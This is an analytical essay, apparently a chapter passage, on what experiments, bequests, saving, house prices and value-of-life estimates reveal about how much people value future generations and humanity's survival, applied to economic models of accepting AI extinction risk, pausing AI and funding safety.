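What people are passing on also matters. *Leaving a legacy*, by Wade-Benzoni, Sondak and Galinsky, reports six experiments in which participants were more generous to later people when dividing burdens than when dividing benefits. These results suggest that people don't give later people one fixed weight, which fits the way answers about saving lives change with the wording.

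A reminder of death can change who receives the money. The Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy* describes an experiment in which some participants first read about a passenger who died in a freak accident on a plane. Participants had a chance to win $1,000 and could promise part of it to a charity for the poor. Some were told that the charity would help people now, and others that it would help people in the future. MarketSmart, a fundraising company, reports the average donations in a blog post.

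| | Charity helps people now | Charity helps people in the future |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder of death | $258 | $100 |
| Reminder of death | $81 | $236 |

If the four groups were the same size, the average gift was $179 without the reminder and about $159 with it. Thinking about death seems to have shifted giving from the present to the future without increasing the total. These figures are second-hand, and the post describes the reminder as a writing exercise rather than a newspaper story, so they should be treated with some caution.

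Wade-Benzoni's explanation is that people who think about death want to leave something that outlasts them. She says that acting for future generations can, paradoxically, be a form of self-interest. If so, a large gift to future generations may reflect how much the donor wants to be part of the future, and be weak evidence of how much the donor cares whether later people live well.

### Six minutes on being remembered

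In *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) tested whether thinking about one's legacy increases donations. They recruited 312 Americans online and asked about half to write a short essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for. All participants then said how much of a possible $10 bonus they would give to an environmental charity.

Those who wrote the essay gave $3.34 on average and the others gave $2.31, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large (P = 0.003). Slightly more of the essay writers gave something (70% compared with 61%), and among people who gave, the essay writers gave more.

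It is less clear that the desire for a legacy caused the larger donations. The control group wrote nothing, so the essay writers may have given the extra dollar because they had spent six minutes thinking about doing good. Writing the essay slightly raised people's ratings of how much their legacy mattered to them, but the evidence that this rise explained the larger donations was weak (P = 0.13). In a pilot study with 245 other people, those who cared more about their legacy also gave more, but this correlation doesn't show that caring about their legacy made them give more.

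The bonus was also a lottery prize. If only one person won it, as in the pilot study, each participant's chance at the $10 was worth about three cents on average, and the extra dollar cost an essay writer about a third of a cent.

Two later results are consistent with this. In the Duke experiments on intentions, an essay about having an impact on future generations kept people from copying a selfish predecessor. Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni (2025) found in *The Andrew Carnegie Effect* that reflecting on their legacy led people to allocate more of their wealth to causes that benefit society. They note that people usually think of legacy in terms of their families, so the wish to leave something behind can benefit either the family line or people outside it, depending on what someone has just been thinking about.

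### Klee, Kandinsky and China

A more recent game, in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (Imada, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), tested whether it matters who the later people are. Each participant chose between 3,600 and 2,700 points. Taking the larger amount cut both of the next participant's options by 900 points, so each participant had to decide whether to give up 900 points to spare a stranger the same loss.

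The researchers first divided 1,393 people into groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. When participants didn't know the next person's group, 49% made the sacrifice, compared with 58% when that person was from their own group and 41% when that person was from the other. A version with 1,781 Japanese participants, in which the next person was Japanese, Chinese or of unknown nationality, showed the same pattern, but its payments were hypothetical.

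People were less generous to successors from a group with a different taste in painting, though 41% still made the sacrifice for them. The difference between a human and a machine is much larger, so people might well leave less to AIs than to humans, even to AIs they believed could feel.

The sacrifice was worth 45 pence, but only one in ten participants was paid based on the decision, so it cost about 4.5 pence on average.

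According to *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (2026), Kamijo and colleagues ran an earlier version of this game in which groups of three had ten minutes to discuss their choice. The sustainable option was chosen by 28% of ordinary groups and 60% of groups in which one member represented future generations. People may neglect future generations partly because nobody represents them in the discussion, though a group may also find it awkward to overrule a member who does.

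### Later players who are already alive

The sums in all these games were small. Hauser and colleagues point out that in several other games, people were about as generous online as in laboratories with stakes ten times higher. But that only extends the evidence from one dollar to about ten. Someone who gives up 50 cents for the next group might not give up a month's wages.

The "future generations" in these experiments are living strangers who take part soon afterwards. In *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior*, the next generation was four people who came to the laboratory about a week later. We might be more generous to real descendants because they may be our relatives, or less generous because they may be much richer than us. Some players may also hope to benefit themselves. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population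 density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), people generally preserved a shared pool more often when they had a 50% chance of inheriting it.

No choice in these games affects whether anyone will exist. Later players who find an empty pool in Hauser and colleagues' game still receive their 50 cents. After each group, there is a 20% chance that no other follows, which resembles extinction, but players can't influence it. Researchers could let players pay to raise the chance of another group, but the people who never got to play would still be alive. This would therefore measure the wish to give strangers a chance to earn money, not the wish for humanity to continue.

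None of these games makes an AI the later beneficiary. The closest evidence is the game in which people gave up a few cents to avoid harming a chatbot, but that chatbot already existed and was sending them pleas. To adapt the pool game, researchers could let a group leave the pool either to five people or to five AI systems, which would receive computing time instead of money. Researchers would also need to ask participants whether they thought the AIs could benefit from computing time.

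Even so, leaving the pool to the AIs would take money from five living people. Someone could choose the people every time without objecting to a peaceful handover, just as they could save a human before a robot without objecting to one.

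## What saving, bequests and giving reveal

Participants in the games gave up a few cents or dollars for the people who came after them, whereas savings and wills can involve everything a person owns. Most people spend nearly all their income on themselves and their children, and give a small share to charity. The 2025 argument that an AI takeover differs from an asteroid relied partly on this behavior, on the grounds that people who cared deeply about humanity's future would save or give away a huge part of their income for future generations.

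The argument's fairly modest conclusion was that people want humanity to continue for reasons besides their own fear of death, but that this wish is not much stronger than their wish to stay alive.

A critic in the same discussion replied that people don't expect their money to affect whether humanity survives. If our ancestors had saved much of their income for us, we would be no more likely to survive, and probably not much better off either. The critic thought a better test would be a vote on whether to accept a much higher risk of human extinction in return for a few extra years of life, and that the result would be predictable.

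A dollar that earns 2% a year grows to more than $52 in 200 years, so the claim that we would be hardly any better off is doubtful. But the point about survival is serious, and we can quantify it.

### What someone shows by keeping $1,000

Suppose a $1,000 donation would raise humanity's chance of survival by one in ten billion. If a woman keeps the money, we learn only that she values this improvement at less than $1,000, and so values survival at less than $10 trillion ($1,000 divided by one ten-billionth). That value can exceed her wealth because it is the rate at which she would trade dollars for small changes in the chance of survival.

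The limit depends entirely on what she thinks her money can do.

| Rise in the chance of survival from $1,000 | Keeping the money shows that she values survival at less than |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10 billion | $10 trillion |
| 1 in 1 trillion | $1,000 trillion |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and most people have probably never thought about it. In any of the three rows, she could value humanity's survival far more than her own life and still keep the money.

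A vote would change the calculation because it would commit everyone else too. If all 8 billion people paid $1,000 and each payment did the same amount of good, the chance of survival would rise by 80 percentage points. Anyone who valued survival at more than $1,250 should then vote for the payment. Someone who values survival at $1 million should therefore refuse to donate alone but vote to make everyone contribute. In reality, many people couldn't pay, and later payments would surely achieve less than the first.

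Survival is a public good, a benefit that everyone receives whether or not they paid for it, and people often give less to public goods than they would like everyone to give. But a yes vote can exaggerate concern, as in the pool game, because the voter gives up so little.

The argument from saving does succeed against one kind of concern for the future, which counts everyone who might live in it. Bostrom has estimated that humanity could spread across the cosmos and eventually support more than 10^23 lives. If a $1,000 donation had a one in ten billion chance of securing that future, it would save 10^13 lives on average. Someone who valued each life at one cent would value the donation at $100 billion. Since hardly anyone gives on that basis, most people either don't value the future this way or think their money has almost no chance of helping. The experiments on population ethics, in which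 people cared little about very large numbers, suggest that the first explanation is at least partly right.

Doubt about the distant future might also explain why people give so little. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, points out that almost nobody would accept a devastating war today because someone calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years. Even experts on housing, who have plenty of data, disagree about what a policy will do in 20 or 30 years. On this view, people refuse such sacrifices because they know how poor our predictions are, not out of "callous disregard for future generations".

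Barnett uses this point to support faster AI development, because he considers its benefits to living people easier to predict. But the same point weakens the argument from saving. If people spend their money on the present because they can't foresee the future, we can infer little from their spending about how much they value the future.

The long-run effect of extinction is unusually easy to predict, since there will be no people, but a donor also needs to know whether her $1,000 makes extinction less likely. People who have studied AI for years disagree about whether even a long pause in its development would do that.

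### Money left by accident and on purpose

Doubts about having any influence don't apply to a person's own children. A mother who leaves her daughter $50,000 can be nearly certain that the money will arrive, so if people save little for their heirs, there must be another reason.

People leave a great deal of money when they die, but they leave some of it by accident. Suppose an 80-year-old widow has $200,000 and spends $10,000 a year, so her money will last until she is 100. If she dies at 85, her children inherit $150,000 that she never meant to leave them. Researchers therefore have to separate bequests people want to leave from savings they didn't live long enough to spend.

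Kopczuk and Lupton (2007), in *To Leave or Not to Leave*, studied about 1,575 single, retired Americans born in 1923 or earlier and interviewed several times between 1993 and 2000. They compared people's spending with what a model predicts for someone with the same wealth, income and life expectancy who wants to leave nothing. From this comparison they inferred who wanted to leave a bequest, whereas earlier research had assumed that parents do and childless people don't.

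About three-quarters behaved as though they wanted to leave a bequest, and they spent about 25% less than they otherwise would have. Kopczuk and Lupton estimate that 78% of the whole group's wealth will go to heirs, and that 53% of that is due to the wish to leave a bequest. The owners would therefore spend $22 of every $100, leave $41 because they want to, and leave $37 that they would have left anyway.

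Living on a quarter less is a much larger sacrifice than anyone made in the experimental games. The model can't separate a wish to leave money from other reasons for keeping it, such as the status wealth brings. Fear of medical bills is a less likely explanation, because people who expected higher bills were no more likely to behave as though they wanted to leave a bequest. The estimates cover only one generation, many of whom lived through the Great Depression and may have been unusually careful with money.

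Lockwood (2018), in *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*, inferred a bequest motive from what retirees don't buy. An annuity turns savings into an income for life, which should appeal to people who care only about their own spending, since they gain nothing from money left over when they die. Yet most retirees buy neither annuities nor long-term care insurance. Their choices make more sense if they also value leaving money to others, and if bequests are a luxury good, meaning that people devote a larger share of their wealth to bequests as they get richer.

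In Lockwood's explanation, a bequest can be partly accidental and partly intended. A man may be willing to keep $100,000 in case he needs a nursing home partly because his children will get the money if he doesn't. One estimate is that only about half of single retirees would leave a bequest if they had full insurance at fair prices.

Lee and Tan (2019) found that when retirees received higher Social Security benefits, about half of the extra money went to bequests. The share was only around 20% for most of the wealth distribution but rose sharply among the richest tenth, which again suggests that bequests are a luxury. A retired cleaner who spends her whole pension may care about her grandchildren as much as a retired banker who leaves them a house.

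Bequests also exclude most of what parents do for their children. For example, a mother who pays for her son's degree has already passed on much of her wealth. Economists disagree about how much of all wealth comes from earlier generations, partly because they differ on how to treat spending on education and the growth of an inheritance after the heir receives it. Kopczuk and Lupton cite estimates of 17% and 46% by one method, and 20% and 81% by another.

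### Do parents treat their children's income as their own?

Even a deliberate bequest may have little to do with the heir's welfare. Kopczuk and Lupton found that having children only weakly predicted whether someone wanted to leave money. The economist Michael Hurd had earlier found that older people with children ran down their wealth faster than those without, even when both groups started with similar wealth and income. Many people may like the idea of still having wealth when they die, a motive Kopczuk and Lupton call egoistic. Their model assumes this motive, and they found no significant evidence of altruism or of parents using an inheritance to influence their children's behaviour.

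Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1997), in *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers*, tested for altruism in the gifts parents make while alive. In the standard economic model, altruistic parents care about both their own spending and their child's. If they are already giving the child money, they have in effect pooled the family's income and divided it as they think best. Moving a dollar from the child to the parents leaves the pool unchanged, so the parents should give the whole dollar back.

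Suppose the parents earn $90,000, the child earns $30,000, and the parents give the child $10,000. Then $1,000 of the child's income moves to the parents.

| | Parents' income | Child's income | Gift | Parents keep | Child ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $90,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| After it, if parents are altruistic | $91,000 | $29,000 | $11,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
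| After it, at 13 cents per dollar | $91,000 | $29,000 | $10,130 | $80,870 | $39,130 |

The last row uses 13 cents, the upper limit that Altonji and colleagues found in data on American families. Parents gave about 5 cents more for each extra dollar of their own income and about 8 cents less for each extra dollar the child earned, which together make 13 cents. Altonji and colleagues conclude that the data are strong evidence against altruism.

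The data reject a model of altruism in which parents care only about how much each person has to spend. The 13-cent response doesn't show that parents put a low weight on their children's welfare, because the model predicts a response of one dollar whatever that weight is. Parents who cared less might have given the child $2,000 in the first place, but according to the model, they too should have raised their gift by the full $1,000.

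Real parents might respond weakly for several reasons. They may give money for a particular purpose, such as a deposit on a flat, and not adjust it when the child's pay changes. They may not know exactly what the child earns, or may worry that making up every loss would discourage her from working. Some may give in the hope that she will visit more often.

Still, the result is evidence against treating a family as one long-lived person who saves for herself across generations. Someone who wants her family line to continue may not manage her money as though her children's income were her own, and we can't infer how strongly she wants the line to continue from the size of her gifts.

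### Giving to strangers and having children

Most charities help people who are already alive, so even donations to strangers don't clearly show how much donors value humanity's continuation. A donor who supports a food bank instead of research on preventing pandemics may care more about the present, or may be more confident that the food bank works. Knowing exactly how much people give to charity would not distinguish between these reasons.

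Spending on preventing global catastrophes is also hard to interpret. The speaker in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) says that economists have largely neglected the risk of human extinction, although they are used to analysing recessions, floods and wars, after which the economy can recover. There seems to be no agreed total for global spending on reducing that risk, because most of the relevant work also protects people now alive. A government that stockpiles vaccines, for example, is mainly trying to protect its own citizens, and it would have reason to do so even if nobody cared about later generations.

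Someone can also say in a survey that the world should spend a tenth of its income on preventing extinction, yet see little point in paying for it alone.

Governments can make everyone pay, so their budgets might reveal more. In a later online debate about AI, one participant pointed out that climate rules take account of effects decades away and that plans for nuclear waste cover hundreds of years. Another replied that governments spend far less on these than on services for present voters, and may even leave later generations worse off on balance by borrowing to pay for those services. Both are probably right. Governments care somewhat about later people, but much less than about current citizens. However, the budgets show how governments treat people they expect to exist, and provide almost no evidence of how bad it would be if no later people existed.

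Having a child is different, because it creates a later person. But birth rates are still no better a guide than donations to what people would choose if humanity's survival depended on their choice. Defenders of the argument from saving see the fact that people across the world are having fewer children than ever as a sign that they place less importance on having descendants. However, a couple who stop at one child aren't choosing a world without people, since billions of others will have children whatever they do. They may also have stopped because housing is expensive. A couple who have four children may just enjoy raising them.

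### Leases that outlast their owners

House prices seem to offer evidence of how people value a much more distant future. In the United Kingdom and Singapore, some homes are freeholds, which owners hold forever, and others are leaseholds, which they buy for a fixed period and can resell. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2015), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, compared the prices of otherwise similar homes, including leaseholds that last from 99 to 999 years. A freehold buyer's only extra benefit is the use of the home after the lease would have ended, so the difference in price is what buyers pay today for rent a century or more from now.

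If buyers discount future rents at a constant yearly rate, and k is that rate minus the yearly growth in rents, the share of a freehold's value that comes from after year T is

share = e^(−kT)

In Singapore, a freehold typically sells for 15% to 20% more than a 99-year leasehold. Between 13% and 17% of the freehold's price is therefore for the years after the lease would have ended, which makes k, the discount rate minus rent growth, about 1.8% to 2.1%. If buyers expect rents to grow by, say, 0.7% a year, their discount rate is about 2.5% to 2.8%. *Discount Rates for the Very Long Run* (2014), a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives a rate just under 2.6% for payments more than a century away. If k were 6%, the years after the lease would make up only about 0.3% of the price, and buyers would hardly care whether they bought a freehold or a leasehold.

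A home buyer with no children and no interest in the future would pay the same premium for a freehold because she can resell it, so the premium is not evidence that buyers care about people in the next century. Suppose k is 2% and a freehold costs £500,000. A 99-year leasehold on an identical home should cost about £431,000. After 30 years, ignoring general price rises, the freehold is still worth £500,000, while the leasehold has 69 years left and is worth about £374,000. The freehold buyer paid £69,000 more and can sell for £126,000 more, a return of 2% a year on the difference, all of which she receives in her own lifetime.

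Her buyer can reason the same way, and so can the next one. Selfish owners who each look no more than 30 years ahead can therefore put a high price on rents that none of them will live to collect. Giglio and colleagues measured the return that investors accept on very long-lived property. That return is useful to a government deciding whether to build a sea wall, but it doesn't measure altruism.

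The prices are some evidence of what buyers believed. Rents in 2150 are worth something only if people are around to pay them, so buyers who expected humanity to die out within decades would pay almost nothing extra for a freehold. The premium suggests that buyers either expected humanity to last or didn't think about it, but it doesn't show whether they would mind if humanity died out.

### Why people with richer heirs may save less

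A person who cares about her descendants as much as herself may still have a good reason to leave them nothing, which is that she expects them to be rich. Economists express this with the Ramsey rule, named after the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = rate of impatience + (curvature of utility × growth)

Here r is the yearly rate at which someone discounts money for people who live later, and growth is the yearly rise in people's spending. The rate of impatience is how much less the person cares about welfare for each year further in the future it occurs. The curvature of utility is how quickly extra money loses value as a person gets richer. With a curvature of 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and with a curvature of 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

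If spending grows by 2% a year, people will be about 7.2 times as rich in a century. With a curvature of 2, an extra dollar will then do them about one fifty-second of the good it does someone today. A dollar saved at 2% interest will have grown to $7.24, but that will do about 14% as much good as spending the dollar now. Someone with no impatience, who cares about her great-great-grandchildren as much as herself, should therefore spend the dollar now.

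| Rate of impatience | Curvature | Growth | r | Weight of welfare in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| 0% | 2 | 2% | 4% | 100% |
| 2% | 1 | 2% | 4% | 14% |
| 0% | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0% | 2 | −1% | −2% | 100% |

The people in the second and third rows both discount money at 4%, so they would accept and reject the same investments. We couldn't tell from their saving which of them cares fully about the distant future and which cares roughly a seventh as much. The person in the last row expects later people to be poorer, and would save for them even if she lost 1% of the money each year.

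Choices between saving lives now and saving lives later avoid part of this problem. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person, but being rescued matters no less, so expecting later people to be wealthy is no reason to discount their lives.

Beliefs about AI could affect saving in the same way. If a father expects AI to raise incomes by 10% a year for 30 years, he expects his daughter's generation to be about 17 times as rich as his own, so he could stop saving for her even if he loves her just as much.

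The risk of extinction also affects saving, because a bequest is worthless if no heirs survive to use it. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% a year should add about one percentage point to the discount rate, r. Someone who dreads extinction and considers it likely may therefore save less for later generations than someone who has never thought about it. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The risk of one's own death is more tangible and probably affects most people's saving more.

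### Wanting heirs to be well off and wanting there to be heirs

Expecting a good future can make people less keen to save for later generations but more keen for those generations to exist. If people in 2150 will live long, healthy and prosperous lives, they won't need our money, but it would be a greater loss if they were never born. A person who saves nothing because she expects a wonderful future could therefore be among those who most want humanity to continue.

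Someone can also save a great deal without minding whether humanity continues. Suppose a couple leave $1 million to their only son and are quite happy with his decision not to have children. Their bequest shows how much they want him to live well. Their neighbours have nothing to leave but think of their grandchildren as the best thing they ever did. Economists who looked only at bequests would conclude that the first couple cared more about later generations.

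Even the most careful estimates of bequest motives therefore measure, at best, concern for the welfare of heirs the giver has or expects to have. They can't be converted into a value for H, the lost human future, and neither a high nor a low estimate would show whether people want the species to last.

These studies also don't compare human heirs with AI heirs. Participants left their money mostly to relatives, and no published study seems to have examined whether anyone would leave an estate to benefit artificial minds. Even if nearly everyone chose their children, that wouldn't show that they prefer human successors, just as saving a person before a robot doesn't show it.

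## How much survival is worth to people now alive

Extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, and people pay to avoid dying whether or not they care about later generations. Economists have measured how much they pay, so we can estimate what people would spend to avoid extinction in their own lifetime even if they didn't care about their descendants.

### $100,000 to remove a 1% risk

If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 for a safety measure that lowers their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, they pay $10 million in total and the measure saves, on average, one of them. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money for small changes in risk, not what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

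Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* where estimates of the value of a statistical life come from. Researchers ask people directly, look at what they spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms, or measure how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

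In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's income, as American GDP per head is about $85,000. People could spread the cost over time, and Jones suggests that 5% to 10% of income a year might be appropriate for a risk that falls within the next 10 to 20 years.

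The sum would be the same if the 1% risk came from heart attacks. People who cared nothing about later generations would therefore still pay a great deal to avoid extinction, so heavy spending on prevention would not show that people want humanity to continue.

To isolate that wish, researchers could ask people how much they would pay to prevent a disease that will certainly kill a random 1% of the world's people, and how much to prevent an event with a 1% chance of killing everybody. Each person's risk and the average number of deaths are the same in both cases, but only the event could end humanity. If a woman would pay $100,000 to prevent the disease and $150,000 to prevent the event, the extra $50,000 implies that she values humanity's continuation at $5 million, or half as much as her own life. Part of the difference might instead reflect horror at losing everyone at once. Nobody seems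 to have asked people for both amounts.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give an evolutionary reason to expect people to be more averse to a risk of everyone dying together than to separate individual risks. A family or a species can make up for individual deaths by having more children, but it can't recover if everyone dies at once.

The $100,000 is also an extrapolation, because most estimates come from risks of around one in 10,000. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop a particle collider that some people feared would destroy the Earth, discusses the judge Richard Posner's view that willingness to pay is not proportional to risk. The article rejects any adjustment for this, arguing that a life is worth the same however likely it is to end. That may be a good rule for a court, but it isn't evidence of what people would actually pay.

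### Growth against extinction

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published version 2024), Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. The first example is an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year of use but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1% chance of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so using the AI is worthwhile at first.

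As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, and staying alive becomes more valuable by comparison. They should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which is measured by the curvature of utility, as in the Ramsey rule. With a curvature of 1, known as logarithmic utility, they should continue for 40 years, which would make consumption 55 times as high and carry a 33% total risk of extinction. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the AI carried a 2% risk each year, they should not start in either case.

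In the second model, humanity faces a single risk of extinction at the outset. If it survives, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year, or consumption immediately becomes unlimited. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
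|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If the curvature of utility is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies little risk, because there is a limit to how much it can benefit anyone. Longer lives have no such limit, so they justify far more risk. In slides from a later talk, Jones (2025) explains that each person dies either of cancer or of AI, and only the total risk matters. That is true for someone concerned only with her own survival, but unlike cancer, AI could also end humanity. Jones acknowledges in the earlier paper that many people see a difference between the two risks, and that they might therefore accept less risk from AI.

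Jones's calculation includes people born later, but it gives the same limits for a selfish person who has a 1% chance of dying each year and discounts her own future by 1% a year. With a curvature of 2 and unlimited consumption, giving later people more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves the death rate. The limit rises in the second case because later people would live longer too, and Jones adds up all their extra years. Someone who reasons this way would accept a nine-in-ten chance that no later people exist in return for longer lives for them if they do, but presumably few people who want humanity to continue would agree.

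Jones doesn't claim to know which curvature is right. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which fit most estimates from people's behaviour, and find that society might do best not to develop such AI if it can't eliminate the risk. They also point out that a few company heads and political leaders will probably make the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks.

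### What to spend on making AI safer

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway and examines how much to spend on making it safer. In his main case, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He sets the curvature at 2 and gives later generations no weight.

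Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1%. It was zero in about a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

To include some concern for later people, Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population and values a newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples the value at stake, which raises the best share to 29.5% in the main case and to an average of 18.4% in the simulations.

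These shares are probably too high. At current incomes, spending 15.8% for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The March 2025 draft seems to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of income, which would understate the cost of safety by a factor of ten.

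With that corrected, the first dollar spent in the main case buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so a selfish population should spend nothing. Counting the later generation raises this to about $1.27, enough to justify some spending, so whether to spend at all would depend on concern for later people. The $100,000 that each person would pay to remove a 1% risk doesn't depend on this calculation, and cheaper ways of reducing the risk could still be worthwhile on selfish grounds. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article about the research for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

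### $400 billion for present people, $5 a year for the future

Shulman and Thornley use cost-benefit analysis, as US agencies do for road safety and pollution, to assess catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people through nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. They draw on published estimates to put an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

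They propose a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Valued at $7 million each and discounted at 7% a year for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion. Americans already alive would receive about $517 billion of this benefit, so the package would be worth more than it costs even if benefits to later generations were excluded.

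The costs are fairly well documented, but the 0.1-point reduction is a judgement. On these cautious assumptions, the benefit to living Americans would be less than the cost if the true reduction were below about 0.08 points. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that figure, and less cautious figures for the value of life and the discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

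Some measures would do little for people now alive but a lot for humanity's future. The main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund such measures to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral commitment. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think could pay for extensive refuges.

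The $5 is an illustrative figure rather than a measurement. For comparison, the package's $646 billion benefit comes to about $196 per American a year over the decade. Shulman and Thornley believe most people have limited concern for the existence of future generations, and that voters would reject a government that imposed heavy sacrifices for it. One critic replied that people may be willing to make a special effort to avoid being the generation that ends humanity, out of duty to the past as well as the future.

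Refuges could help settle how much people value humanity's survival apart from their own. A voter who supports a tax for a refuge, knowing that its places will go to strangers, can't be trying to save her own life. The amount she would be willing to pay in tax would show how much she wants humanity to continue better than anything she pays for vaccines.

### When self-interest favours faster AI

The 2025 argument comparing an AI takeover with the passing of a generation relies on Jones for its claim that people now alive should want AI sooner, unless they are unusually averse to risk or think AI is very likely to kill them. The suggested threshold is about 15%, and anyone who puts the risk of extinction below that should favour speed.

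Jones's results support the 15% figure only under some conditions. If AI halves the death rate, a selfish person should accept a 15% risk whether her utility is logarithmic or has a curvature of 2 or 3. If AI brings only 10% growth, she should accept the risk with logarithmic utility but refuse it with a curvature of 2 or 3. For most plausible preferences, the selfish case for developing AI quickly depends on AI lowering the death rate.

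A wish for humanity to continue lowers the acceptable risk. Let R be the highest risk a selfish person would accept, and let h be the value she gives humanity's continuation, measured in multiples of her own remaining life. If AI would improve her life but leave h unchanged, the highest risk she should accept is

R / (1 + h(1 − R))

With a curvature of 2 and longer lives, the limit R is 29%. Jones's single future generation corresponds to an h of 2, which lowers R to 12%. The table shows how large h must be before she should reject AI at various levels of risk.

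| What AI brings | Selfish limit | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, curvature 2 | 4.9% | 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% growth and longer lives, curvature 2 | 29% | 39 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| 10% growth, almost logarithmic utility | 35% | 52 | 9.2 | 3.8 |

A zero means that self-interest alone is enough to reject AI. At a 10% risk, someone who values humanity's future at four times her own life should reject it in all three cases. At a 1% risk, she should usually accept it unless she values humanity's future far more than that.

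The formula assumes that she values humanity's continuation as such. If she cares instead about how well each later person lives, and AI would improve their lives as much as hers, her limit stays at R.

Another option is to delay AI. A defender of the 2025 argument considered a ten-year pause that halves a 2% risk of extinction. About 63 million people die each year now, and the defender assumed an average of 68 million deaths a year during the pause. That makes 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population. If AI could have saved all of these people, the pause would lower present people's chance of survival by 8.3 percentage points, while the reduced extinction risk would raise it by one. The pause would be worthwhile only for someone whose h was above 7.3. A two-year pause that also halved the risk would require an h of only about 0.7.

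It is very optimistic to assume that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrives. If it prevented one in ten, the ten-year pause would lower a person's chance of survival by 0.83 percentage points, and selfish people should support it. Age matters too. A 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, so even a 20-year pause would be in his interest if it cut the risk of extinction by more than that. An old person might reasonably want AI as soon as possible. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to Jones's model. Since a coding error was corrected in August 2025, it finds that some delay is best in certain cases.

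### Giving the successors a value

Jones treats a world without humans as worth zero. Growiec and Prettner do the same explicitly, since they measure welfare only by what happens to people. In these models, the outcome when an AI kills everyone has the same value whether the AI then fills the galaxy with happy minds or with nothing of value.

Suppose a woman gives the AI civilisation some value, after allowing for the chance that its members feel nothing. In the formula, h is then the value she gives humanity's future minus the value she gives the AIs' future. If h is 6.8 when she gives the AIs no value, she accepts a risk of up to 5% in the case with longer lives and a curvature of 2. If she values their civilisation half as much as the human one, her limit rises to 8.5%. If she values the two equally, her limit is 29%, the same as for a selfish person. Only someone who prefers the AI civilisation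 should accept more. She would still pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of being killed, because that sum concerns her own life.

Nobody dies early in a peaceful handover, so the value of a statistical life can't be used to judge whether people would accept one. A defender of the 2025 argument proposed a thought experiment about such cases that compares two futures. In the first, everyone now alive enjoys another 100 years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens inherit the world. In the second, everyone now alive has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. Most people would probably choose the first, but that shows only that they don't value the species above a century of happiness and an escape from misery.

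It would be more informative to offer everyone a choice between an ordinary life followed by human successors and the same life with some extra good years followed by AI successors. The number of extra years it took for a person to choose the AI successors would show how much extra life she would give up to have human ones.
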